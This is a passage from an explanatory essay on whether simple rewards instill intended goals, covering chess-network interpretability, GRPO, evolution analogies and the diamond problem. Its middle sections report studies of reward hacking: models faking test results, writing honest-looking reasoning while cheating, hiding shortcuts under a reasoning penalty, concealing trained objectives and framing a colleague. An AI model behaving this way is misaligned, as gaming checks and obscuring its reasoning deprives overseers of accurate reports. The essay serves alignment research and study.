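In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested whether a network that finds a winning move plays it. They applied the logit lens to the same Leela network, and the moves read from each layer served as a complete player. Deeper layers generally played better. In a tournament, ratings rose from 351 before the first layer to 1670 just before the last, and 2268 at the final output.

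In many puzzles, however, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles using filters like Jenner's. They also required that the network find the rest of the winning line when given the first move. In 87.3 percent of the puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, giving up material for a larger gain later. The network usually chose a quiet move instead. Almost half of the puzzles ended in checkmate.

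Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. This suggests that the earlier layers had not hit on the right move just by luck. In 63.4 percent of the puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the last step of the last layer.

They then measured what kind of move each layer favored, using an older version of Stockfish to score features such as king safety. Early and middle layers favored moves that threatened the opponent, while later layers gave more weight to the player's own safety. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. The table shows how often different parts of the system favored the winning move.

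| Part of the system | Forgotten puzzles where it favored the winning move |
|---|---|
| Policy head, normal output | 0% (by selection) |
| Policy head with steering | 71.7% |
| Value head, comparing the winning move with the network's choice | 97.0% |
| Search that produces training targets | 99.4% |

The last row helps locate the fault. If the search that Leela's policy head imitates also preferred the safe move in these positions, the network would be correctly copying a bad target, and the training objective would be to blame. Flawed targets caused the searchless network of Ruoss and colleagues to play indecisively in won positions.

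Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on each forgotten puzzle, with the settings used in training, to see what the target would have been. On average, 93.1 percent of the search's visits went to the winning move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards that move, but they most likely never came up. (The network's real targets came from searches by an earlier Leela network, which may have been less reliable in such positions.)

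This suggests that the network learned to mark down sacrifices from other positions. In most positions, a player who gives up a queen loses, so marking down sacrifices usually brings the policy closer to the search. The last layer greatly improves play overall, as measured by ratings, but in the rare positions where a sacrifice wins, marking it down removes the right move.

The habit mainly affects the network's first suggestion, so it may not be a proxy goal such as "keep the king safe." Leela's value head, which shares almost all of the network with the policy head, rated the winning move higher in nearly every case. With enough search, the full engine finds the winning move too, although it has to search longer with the last layer than it would with the layer before. The actor and critic also diverged in CoinRun, but neither responded to the coin, whereas Leela's value head does respond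 to what wins.

The evidence that a preference for safety causes the failures is weaker than the evidence that the failures exist. With the same steering, the network also solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved, so the steering does more than undo the last layer's override. The steered network solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggression, so a more aggressive player should do better on them whatever caused the original mistakes.

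*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support, using different methods on a newer Leela network. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. Lin and colleagues traced this to features that gave too much weight to one pawn's defensive role. This is a single case, but a lack of skill is an unlikely explanation because a mate in one needs no deep calculation.

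### Arithmetic from many partial rules

A network can also perform a task without anything as orderly as look-ahead. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". By patching one component at a time, they found a small set that accounted for 96 percent of the performance of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough.

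Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond to a range of values for one of the two input numbers, or to a pattern such as both being odd. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest probability because many of these neurons raise it at once. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to simple rules. They call this mechanism a bag of heuristics and distinguish it both from a general method, like the column subtraction children learn, and from a memorized table of answers.

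Subtraction takes one line of code, but the network has hundreds of partial rules and apparently no component that carries out the whole operation. These models learned from text, not from a reward for correct sums, so reinforcement learning might not produce the same thing. Still, the result shows that a network can perform well on a task with a very short definition without containing anything that resembles that definition. A game player built this way might have no goal to find. It would win where its rules happened to work together and fail elsewhere without pursuing a different goal.

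### From a circuit to a goal

A circuit is a group of components that together do one job. Researchers can use patching and ablation to show that a circuit affects behavior in the situations they test, but not that it determines behavior in every situation. For example, someone who knew only about Leela's look-ahead circuit would have wrongly predicted that Leela would play the winning move in each of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

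Finding a circuit also doesn't show exactly what a player's goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the same behavior fits more and more specific goals, and this objection applies to a network's internals too. A circuit that finds paths to checkmate would be equally useful to a player that aims to win and to one that aims to win without losing its queen. To tell them apart, researchers would still need a position where the player can win only by losing its queen, and they would have to check both the move and what produced it.

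Failing to find a proxy goal is weak evidence that none exists. The researchers who studied the mouse knew what cheese looked like and where to search for it, but still missed some of the circuits that track it. An unknown proxy would be harder to find because nobody would know what to train a probe on.

A circuit can explain a failure that scores leave ambiguous. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban network, which trained on 10 by 10 grids, could solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 15 by 15 but no larger. The score alone doesn't show whether the network had stopped pursuing the target or could no longer find the way. Its activations showed that on large boards, planned paths faded before they connected a box to its target. When the researchers multiplied the weights that sustain these paths by 1.2, which strengthened the signal without changing the network's goal, it solved zigzag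 levels up to 25 by 25.

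## Language models trained on short, checkable rewards

The mice and the Sokoban players started from random parameters, so whatever they ended up pursuing came from the reward and the levels they trained on. But a language model is trained on rewards only after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. By then it can already do arithmetic, write programs and describe what people usually want.

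### How an automatic check becomes a reward

Many of these later rewards are about as short as the one for the cheese. For a math problem, a program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the known one. For a programming task, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests and gives a reward if they pass. Training on rewards like these is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

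The update is close to REINFORCE. What the model observes is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In a common version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question. If $G$ answers earn the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, then answer $i$ enters the update with the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

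where REINFORCE would have $R$. Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Each right answer gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In the simplest form every token of an answer shares its weight, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning strengthens the bad reasoning too. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, the weights are zero and the question teaches the model nothing.

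### Concepts that are there before the reward

In the two-cue example, the bigger cue got most of the credit for each reward. In a language model, pretraining determines how big many of the cues are before the first reward. A program that measured politeness would be very long, but a pretrained network probably represents politeness already, because recognizing politeness helps it predict how a conversation continues. Rewarding polite replies then only has to strengthen that representation. The rule "the number of letters in the reply is divisible by seven" fits in one line of code, but a model that reads text in chunks of several letters has no obvious feature for it.

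So for a pretrained model, the length of the reward code is an even worse guide to what is easy to instill. The model may already have learned to solve the problem during pretraining, in which case a correct reward only has to preserve that skill. But it also learns many proxies during pretraining, such as answering in the style that graders like.

### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built what amounts to a language-model version of the maze with the cheese in the corner. They took school-level math problems and had another model write three wrong options for each, based on common mistakes, which gave 1,266 training questions. The right option was placed at random among A, B, C and D in one version of the training set and was always A in the other. Both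 versions correctly rewarded the right option on every question, but in the second, always choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problems.

The study covered ten models from three families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. After training with the correct answer's position shuffled, Qwen2.5 1.5B got about 67 percent right and chose A 33 percent of the time. When A had always been correct in training, it got about 26 percent right, roughly chance, and chose A 99 percent of the time. Between the same two conditions, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82 percent right to 31 percent. The larger Qwen models kept their high accuracy and showed little bias toward A.

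That last result differs from CoinRun, where agents with different random starting parameters all ran past the coin. Here the reward was just as ambiguous, but some models kept solving the problems. Their existing skill may have protected them. A model that can solve nearly every problem already gets the reward, and when all its answers to a question are right, GRPO changes nothing. But skill can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B was also good at these problems and collapsed. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine which models are susceptible.

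The order of training probably made the shortcut more likely. The models answered with only a letter in the first stage, gave the letter before their reasoning in the second, and reasoned first only in the third. A model that has to answer immediately can't work through a problem step by step, so for two stages choosing "A" was a much easier way to get the reward than solving the problem. By the third stage, many models may already have been choosing A on every question, and a model with a perfect score has nothing left to learn from the reward. The blocking in Brown and Young's mazes worked the same way.

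The models' written reasoning suggests that the training had not just destroyed their arithmetic. When asked how much more one juice box cost than another, the biased Qwen2.5 3B correctly worked out 2 dollars, which was option D, but then chose A, which was 3. The table shows how often an AI judge found that a model's reasoning supported the right answer but its chosen option was wrong.

| Model | Trained with shuffled options | Trained with the answer always at A | After 200 more steps with shuffled options |
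|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.4% | 8.9% | 8.1% |

A model that always chooses A is right by luck on about a quarter of the questions, so the figure can't exceed about 75 percent. If the judge is reliable, the 3B model had worked out most of the problems it got wrong. A stricter check, which compares the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, gives only 19.3 percent for the same model. The two measures differ widely, but even the lower figure is hard to explain if the model had lost its ability to do arithmetic, since that figure was zero after training with shuffled options.

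This is a clearer case of goal misgeneralization than the mouse because the model's text contains the right answer, yet the model gives a different one. But it is also a weaker case. Writing "A" takes no skill, unlike walking to the corner of an unfamiliar maze, so the models may have acquired a fixed habit rather than a goal.

The habit of choosing A did carry over to other questions, though. On 50 general questions about subjects like biology and formal logic, the 1.5B model's share of A answers rose from 27 to 77 percent. Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to recommend a career, either killing people for money or honest work. After training with shuffled options, the 1.5B model recommended killing in 4 percent of 50 tries. After the biased training, it did so in 84 percent of tries when killing was option A and never when it was option B, so it had learned to prefer the letter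 A rather than killing. This result comes from a single prompt, and most of the larger models almost never recommended killing.

The extra training with shuffled options, which consisted entirely of corrective cases, almost completely repaired the 3B model's choices on math. The 1.5B model did less well. It still recommended killing in 70 percent of tries, and in two of its three runs it chose A on about 84 percent of the general questions. Evidently, corrective cases in one subject do not always remove a proxy in another.

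### Making the tests pass

An answer key can be right every time, but tests for a program are usually less reliable because a program can pass them without solving the intended problem.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately left three such gaps in a programming environment. They were repeating an Anthropic experiment using publicly available models and code. A model could return an object programmed to count as equal to whatever the test compared it with, end the program with a success code before the tests had run, or add a file that changed the test report to "passed". The reward was essentially one point for passing the tests. The problems were so hard that honest attempts seldom passed (Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent of them).

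In one setting, the instructions described the holes in plain English and asked the models not to use them. The researchers trained four models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, and all four learned to use the holes under most training settings. In another setting, the instructions did not mention the holes, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as blog posts and research papers, that described the tricks. Both Olmo models again learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

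The GPT-OSS result shows a limit of ready-made concepts. The documents taught the models about the tricks but, by themselves, mostly didn't make the models more inclined to use them. Reward can strengthen a trick only if some sampled answer contains it. If a model tries the trick in one answer out of a thousand, a group of 8 answers has a 0.8 percent chance of including an example, and a group of 64 has about a 6 percent chance. Golechha and colleagues had to enlarge the groups and encourage exploration in other ways before models given only the documents learned to cheat. When they combined the documents with instructions that described the holes, all four models learned to cheat.

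Looking at the score during the misbehavior, as with the boat and the mouse earlier, shows that the two studies found different problems. A program that fakes its test report gets the full reward, so this is specification gaming. A model that chooses A on shuffled questions scores at chance, so its reward was sound and it learned something else. The coding models are therefore poor evidence that short goals are hard to instill. If anything, they may have learned the short goal exactly as written, "the tests pass", even though nobody wanted that goal.

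It is less certain that the models pursue passing tests as a goal, since a model could also have learned to paste in one trick by rote. Golechha and colleagues similarly suspected that models given the exact code for the tricks would simply copy it, and they got more interesting results from descriptions in English. One way to tell the difference would be to put a model in an environment where the familiar trick no longer works but another one does. A model that pursues passing tests should look for the other trick.

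If the models had learned only how to pass tests, their behavior elsewhere should have stayed the same, and it mostly did. But in one of the two runs that used the smaller Olmo model and the documents, the model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65 percent of trials of one test. Its average rate of bad behavior across six such tests was 12.8 percent, and an otherwise identical run without the holes had also drifted slightly toward bad behavior. In one setting, the largest GPT-OSS model behaved significantly better after the training than before. It is hard to draw a general rule from these results.

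### What the models wrote about their shortcuts

The juice-box example used the model's written reasoning as evidence of what the model could do, and researchers often read such reasoning to find out what a model's goals are. But training can change the reasoning a model writes without changing how it behaves.

Golechha and colleagues found one way this happens. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model's outputs. In runs where this penalty was larger, models learned to cheat while writing reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem. This is likely because the starting model would have written the same kind of reasoning, so keeping it adds little to the penalty, and the cheat itself takes only a few lines of code.

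Google ran into another example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that included a penalty for taking shortcuts, which was applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that solution features associated with cheating became 26 percent more common over the same run. The model was therefore probably taking more shortcuts by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This was a small run and not part of any model that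 Google released. The intended goal can be stated in three words, "don't take shortcuts", but the penalty instead reduced how much the model talked about them.

### Objectives that researchers put in on purpose

Researchers can reliably get a narrow objective into a language model. Those who study how to detect hidden goals do it routinely, because they need models that have such goals.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B in three stages to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that many developers use to score a model's answers in place of a fixed check. The flaws were made up. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it fits badly, and to numbers with needless decimals.

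1. The model trained on synthetic documents describing 52 such biases, which the documents attributed to a study from Oxford.
2. The researchers collected six answers to each of a large number of ordinary questions. For four of them, the instructions told the model to maximize the reward model's score, and the opening of its private reasoning was already filled in with a plan to exploit the biases. A classifier counted how many biases each answer used. The researchers then paired the two answers that used the most with the two that used the fewest, and trained the model to make the first kind more probable relative to the second. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO).
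3. Further training of the same type taught the model to conceal the objective when questioned.

The researchers kept five of the biases out of the second stage. Afterwards, the model exploited those five more often too, although training had not rewarded it for doing so, which shows that it had learned something more general than a list of habits. Before the third stage, the model could also explain that it was doing what reward models rate highly.

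The Llama model's objective still seems to be closer to "exploit the biases in the first-stage documents" than to "exploit whatever biases reward models have". The five biases had been in those documents, so the model already knew about them. When the researchers described an entirely new bias in a news article and then asked a question, the model exploited the bias only slightly more often if the article attributed it to a reward model than to someone else, such as a mathematician, and the difference was within the margin of error. The result was stronger in a version of the experiment with another model, Haiku, where the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

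The training method also mattered. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model just to imitate the high-scoring answers, it used the trained biases more but the five held-out ones less than it had after reading the documents. They suspect that some of those answers didn't use a held-out bias where they could have, and that the model imitated this too. DPO trains the model on the difference between two answers, so if neither uses a held-out bias, the model learns nothing about that bias.

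They also used a tool that splits the network's activity into thousands of separate features. One feature became active whenever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a film recommendation or quoting a country's population, and also when it read the documents about the biases. This looks like a shared representation of the objective, but in the original model the same feature responded to chemistry terms and other technical text. Only an experiment that alters the feature could show that it drives the behavior.

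This is good evidence that a language model can take on a specified objective and apply it in cases it wasn't trained on. It offers little support for short reward functions, because scoring the objective took a classifier and dozens of separate biases, and the model learned it mostly from text, first from documents and then from answers it wrote under explicit instructions. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 14 hidden behaviors in the same Llama model, including flattery, self-promotion and secret political loyalties. Nobody could score these behaviors with a line of code, but they are easy to describe to a model trained on text about similar behavior in people.

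### Does a model that games its tests want reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* predicted that reinforcement learning would not produce agents that value reward for its own sake. When language models began to cheat on their tests, many readers thought this refuted the prediction. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, replied in a later essay that the cheating had little to do with the prediction.

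The reply distinguishes two meanings of "reward hacking". One is raising the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that computes it. The other is specification gaming, such as writing the expected test results into a program. Turner argues that nearly everything observed so far is the second kind. In a comment on another study, TurnTrout accepts that a model that games its specification optimizes for something, like passing the tests, but not for reward itself. As evidence, the essay cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* experiment, in which researchers tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

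A low rate like that is weaker support than it looks. It shows that one model under one training plan seldom developed a habit of tampering, and a model that wanted reward might still not tamper if it had never learned that tampering increases reward. Turner admits that reading a model's reasoning wouldn't settle the question either. "To get higher reward, I should do X" might express a desire for reward, but it might equally be a loose way of talking about doing well, an imitation of how AIs in stories talk, or a step towards some other goal.

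Turner has also given up the original argument that reward is unlikely to become one of an agent's main goals because those goals form early in training, before the agent learns that reward exists. This may be true of a robot that starts from random parameters, but a language model has been trained on text about reward, and about AIs that crave it, before its reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur from the start and be strengthened by training. Partly for this reason, since 2022 Turner has come to consider reward optimizers more likely, and thinks one would be easy to build deliberately. The method, which resembles the one Sheshadri and colleagues used, is to tell the model to pursue reward while it writes its answers, then train it on those answers with the instruction removed.

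Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a reward-seeking model. Under the essay's criteria, a model would refute this prediction if it chose reward over finishing the task more than 70 percent of the time, on varied tasks, and pursued the reward signal itself. The result wouldn't count if someone had caused the behavior by instructing the model to seek reward or training it on demonstrations.

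The best reply is *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. It argues that "do what scores well" is one simple goal that fits every task in a modern training run. If a run has a hundred kinds of task in equal shares, a habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn credit in all of the answers, compared with 1 percent for a habit specific to one kind of task. Turner's 2022 essay allowed for an effect like this. Language models now train on a great many tasks, and they already have the concept of a grader when this training starts.

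Redwood Research also argues that reward is only one of several goals with this advantage. A model might instead care about how strongly training reinforces its current action, or about being the model that people end up deploying. Language model training typically gives one reward at the end of each answer, and under that setup a model that wants the whole answer to score well behaves identically to one that wants only its current action reinforced. Redwood considers it far from certain that any of these goals will arise, and it doesn't count rote tricks, such as writing in the answers to faulty tests, as seeking reward. Its view of present-day cheating is therefore closer to Turner's than the disagreement suggests.

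OpenAI has reported that its models increasingly reason about how someone might be grading or overseeing them, which it calls metagaming. The increase appeared in games as well as in tests of capability and alignment, as one would expect if training strengthens a general interest in graders. But OpenAI also notes that it may be hard to establish whether models reason this way because satisfying the grader is itself a goal or because it helps them achieve other goals.

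One proposed way to tell whether a model wants reward on the task at hand is what Redwood Research calls an honest test. The developers truthfully offer the model full control over its own training inside a sealed-off computer and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants this reward should take the offer, but it might suspect a trap and decline, in which case the developers would learn nothing.

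For a designer with a short, checkable goal, the more pressing comparison may be between "do the task" and "satisfy the check". Both goals apply to every kind of task, and a pretrained model understands both. They earn the same reward where the check is sound. Where the check has a hole and the task is hard, satisfying the check earns more, so training on that task pushes the model toward the wrong goal. Nearly all the tasks in the environment that Golechha and colleagues built were of this kind. Closing the holes would remove this pressure, but both goals would then earn equal reward, so training would not favor doing the task over satisfying the check.

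## Evolution and the diamond problem

The systems in these experiments were either narrow, like the Go programs, or had learned from human writing before they were trained on any reward. Nobody has trained a broadly capable mind from scratch on one simple measure of success. People instead argue from human evolution, which seems to have been such an experiment, and from the thought experiment of building an AI that makes as much diamond as it can.

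### One measure, many desires

Natural selection favors inherited variants that leave more copies of themselves. Suppose ten organisms carry variant A and ten carry variant B, and a carrier of A leaves three offspring on average while a carrier of B leaves four. After seven generations there are 21,870 carriers of A and 163,840 of B, so B has grown from half of the population to 88 percent. This result depends only on how many copies each variant leaves, not on how it produces them.

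An animal can also spread its genes by helping relatives, who are likely to carry the same variants. Inclusive genetic fitness therefore counts copies that a variant passes on through relatives as well as those it passes on through its carrier's own offspring. A variant that makes an animal help a relative spreads when

$$r\,b > c$$

where $b$ is the number of extra offspring the relative has, $c$ is the number the helper gives up, and $r$ is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full sisters. Giving up one child so that a sister can raise three more meets the condition, because 1.5 is more than 1.

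This measure is about as short to state as the reward for winning a game of chess. Yet the people evolution produced want food, sex, status and music. They eat sugar even when it harms them, and they use contraception. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides therefore describe living things as adaptation executers rather than fitness maximizers. A taste for salt helped people's ancestors when salt was hard to get, and people today act on the same taste whether or not it still helps. Some brain mechanisms do pursue goals, but these are goals like staying warm or protecting an infant.

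Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) why evolution didn't produce a desire for fitness itself. An animal that wanted only fitness, and knew enough biology, would eat because eating leads to offspring. Tooby and Cosmides doubt that any computational system could have such a goal. Yudkowsky thinks that one could, but that evolution had no easy way to produce it. An apple eaten in autumn becomes fat, which helps an animal survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. No early brain could work that out, but a brain that found apples tasty could learn to get more of them. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get what already felt good. Replacing all those rewards with one concept of fitness would have been a much larger change, and nobody had the concept until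 the twentieth century.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, also by Yudkowsky, applies this to AI. It argues that human evolution is the only known case in which an outer process of optimization produced a general intelligence, and that a "very exact, very simple loss function" there failed to produce a mind that pursues it. A loss function is a score that training tries to make small. The essay also says that selection corrects a false belief about where the lions are, because the belief soon gets a creature into trouble, whereas desires that merely coincide with fitness cause no trouble until circumstances change. For humans, circumstances changed late, so someone who had watched people for tens of thousands of years would have seen sex lead to children throughout and could have concluded that people wanted to spread their genes.

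Unlike the agents in the mazes, people now understand that they were shaped by selection for genetic fitness, and they still don't adopt it as their goal. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI imagines an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. Most people would be horrified by the offer, though a fitness maximizer would be delighted. A very capable AI could likewise understand exactly what its designers had rewarded without caring about it.

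### Genomes don't learn to like sugar

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that selection doesn't train brains the way gradient descent trains a network. (The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that the methods for controlling its goals fail to keep up with.) Selection changes genomes, which build brains with certain reward circuits, and each brain then learns from its own experience. If a brain makes two updates per second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion of them before selection acts on the next generation, and most of what it learned is lost when it dies.

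On this view, people in ancestral and modern conditions are the results of separate training runs, with similar reward circuits but different experiences, rather than one trained system tested in two places. The equivalent in the cheese maze would be to train one mouse with the cheese in the corner and another in different mazes, then find that the two behave differently. That difference wouldn't show that either mouse had learned the wrong goal.

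Pope's distinction matters for short reward functions because it separates finding a reward function from learning with it, two steps that the evolution argument treats as one. Selection on genomes resembles a search for a good reward function. Singh and colleagues ran such a search and found that their agents got more food when the reward also covered things other than eating. The difference between fitness and a taste for sugar arises at this first step, before any brain has learned anything. The CoinRun agent had exactly the right reward function but failed during learning.

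How a single person learns is a closer comparison. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* proposes it, treating the brain's reward circuits as the training signal and a person's values as the outcome, and adds that it doesn't lead to the same conclusion. What people come to value is related to what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up enjoying the company of dogs, for example, usually goes on wanting dogs to be well. But people don't simply come to value reward. Few would press a button that stimulated their reward circuits as strongly as possible and killed everyone else. This is encouraging for a designer who wants an AI to care about things in the world, but it is little evidence about simple goals, because nobody can write down the brain's reward function and check whether people learned what it expresses.

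Pope concludes that once we understand why human desires came apart from fitness, and see that the cause is absent from AI training, evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, since no past case has exactly the same mechanism. A commenter on Mowshowitz's response defends Pope with an example. Take the hypothesis that agents trained by reinforcement learning just do what they were trained to do. It predicts good results for a well-designed AI. It also predicts that ancestral and modern people will behave very differently, because their brains trained on different experiences. Seeing that difference therefore doesn't count against the hypothesis. (The commenter thinks the hypothesis is false, but closer to the truth than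 most readers of the forum believe.)

The commenter's point seems right, and it narrows what the evolution argument can show. Human evolution is a counterexample to the idea that optimizing hard for a simple measure must produce a mind that aims at it. The CoinRun agents are another, produced by a mechanism much closer to the one AI developers use. The human example adds scale, since the result was a species that can understand its own origins, but we can't infer from it how often gradient descent fails in this way.

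### What was the goal supposed to be?

A designer can also choose the training cases, which evolution couldn't. Reliable contraceptives weren't part of ancestral life, so evolution didn't select for people who would respond to them in ways that left the most descendants. A designer who foresaw contraceptives could have included them in training, just as the experimenters moved the cheese. Selection now acts on this case too, because people who want children for their own sake tend to leave more descendants than people who want only sex. Yudkowsky allows that a billion more years of selection might produce real fitness maximizers. Designers can work much faster, but they have to think of the case or have a program that finds it.

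In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack Davis, one character complains that people who argue from evolution won't accept "We train for X and get X" as a step in any plan, although engineers train networks for very specific tasks all the time. Evolution is a counterexample if X was "have as many copies of your genes as possible", because selection didn't produce that goal in people. But if X was "care for your children", training worked rather well. Selection repeatedly favored people who looked after their children, and most people do love their children, even after the arrival of farming, cities and computers.

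Contraception is also a less dramatic break with the past than it first appears, because people have always weighed children against other things they wanted. Long before modern contraceptives, some foraging peoples used infanticide to limit the number of children they raised when parents could not carry and feed another child.

Even the simple measure, fitness, is ambiguous. Soares asks whether parents would object if their children moved from bodies with genomes to silicon, and expects that the parents would still love them. Whether those children would count towards fitness depends on whether it means copies of certain DNA molecules or copies of the same information in any form. The two definitions have given the same count for the whole history of life, much as the coin and the end of the level coincided in CoinRun, so nothing in the evolutionary record determines which one selection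 was "for".

Selection favors different traits at different times, but this doesn't necessarily mean that evolution had no fixed goal. Dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened the trees, and light ones returned when the air cleared, but success was measured by number of descendants throughout. Similarly, self-play in Go favors different tactics as the opponent improves, while the reward stays the same.

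Jacob Cannell takes the most favorable view, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). Measured by reproduction, human intelligence has been an enormous success. Cannell argues that if minds regularly turned against the process that made them, we should find the ruins of earlier species whose intelligence led them to stop reproducing, and we don't. This is a good point about performance, but a large population doesn't show that people want to spread their genes, just as a high score in the training mazes doesn't show that the mouse wants cheese.

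### A goal without the complexity of human values

Fitness is a poor test of whether simple goals are easy to give an AI, partly because nobody chose it. The diamond problem starts from a goal that people chose for its simplicity. *Diamond maximizer*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, describes the problem of writing a program that would make about as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. If it is still hard to specify an agent that makes diamond, some of the difficulty of AI alignment must come from something other than the complexity of human values, which many people had assumed was the cause.

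Arbital defines diamond by its chemistry. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and it counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds with exactly four other carbon atoms. The value of a whole history of the universe is then

$$U = \sum_i \int b_i(\tau)\, d\tau$$

where $b_i$ is 1 while carbon atom $i$ has those four bonds and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ is time as a clock traveling with the atom would measure it. A million such atoms that last a year add a million atom-years. Graphite adds nothing, because each of its atoms bonds with only three others.

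The definition doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the highest values of $U$ belong to things we would recognize as diamond. For example, the central carbon atom in the hydrocarbon neopentane counts because it has four carbon neighbors. But the molecule's other four carbon atoms don't count, so an agent could raise $U$ much more by turning its carbon into large crystals.

Several problems remain even without the question of values. The agent's computer is part of the physical world, so the agent has to understand that dropping an anvil on the computer would stop it from making diamonds. The agent must also keep its goal when it modifies itself or builds other agents. To avoid these problems, Arbital describes a simpler version in which the computer is outside the universe and has unlimited computing power. Even this version is unsolved, and the main obstacle appears to be connecting "diamond"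 to whatever model of the world the agent develops, a problem Arbital calls ontology identification.

### When the agent's physics changes

Suppose the agent's first model of the world is a list of atoms, each with a label for its element and a list of its bonds. The programmers write $U$ to look up the label "carbon". The agent then discovers that a model with protons, neutrons and electrons makes better predictions. The new model has no entry called "carbon", so $U$ finds no diamonds anywhere and gives every plan the same value.

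The agent needs a translation $\varphi$ that maps each state $s$ of the new model to a state of the old one, so that it can evaluate plans with $U(\varphi(s))$. But several translations fit the old cases. One might identify carbon by its six protons and another by its atomic weight of 12. They agree on about 99 percent of the carbon on Earth, but carbon-13 has six protons and an extra neutron, so a crystal of pure carbon-13 counts as diamond under the first translation but not the second. A chemist would readily choose the first. The programmers would have to get the agent to make the same choice, and then a similar one when it replaces particles with quantum fields or with a theory nobody has thought of yet.

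An ordinary agent might never encounter a case where the translations differ. A maximizer is more likely to, because it searches through everything it could build to find what scores highest. The definition of diamond is short only in a language that already has words for carbon and bonds, and an agent that revises its concepts keeps changing that language.

A further problem is that a learned system's reward comes from something it can sense. An AI rewarded when a camera shows a diamond would also be rewarded for moissanite, a silicon carbide gem that looks much the same. *AGI Ruin* argues that no known method uses rewards and sensory data to make a system's goal refer reliably to things in the world rather than to what its sensors show. MIRI grants that this can happen by accident, and that people care about things outside their heads.

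### Turner's plan for training a diamond-maker

Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how ordinary methods might get around these obstacles. Turner calls it a plausible story with many invented details. The aim is an AI that makes a great many diamonds, even if it kills everyone in the process. The plan uses Turner's idea of shards, which are learned influences that affect decisions in particular situations.

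1. A large network learns to predict images, text and other data with more material about diamonds than usual. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk to diamonds because they want them. By now it should have a concept of diamond much like ours.
2. Policy-gradient training rewards the robot for approaching diamonds. Because the concept is already there, Turner expects "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" to be an easy change for the network to make.
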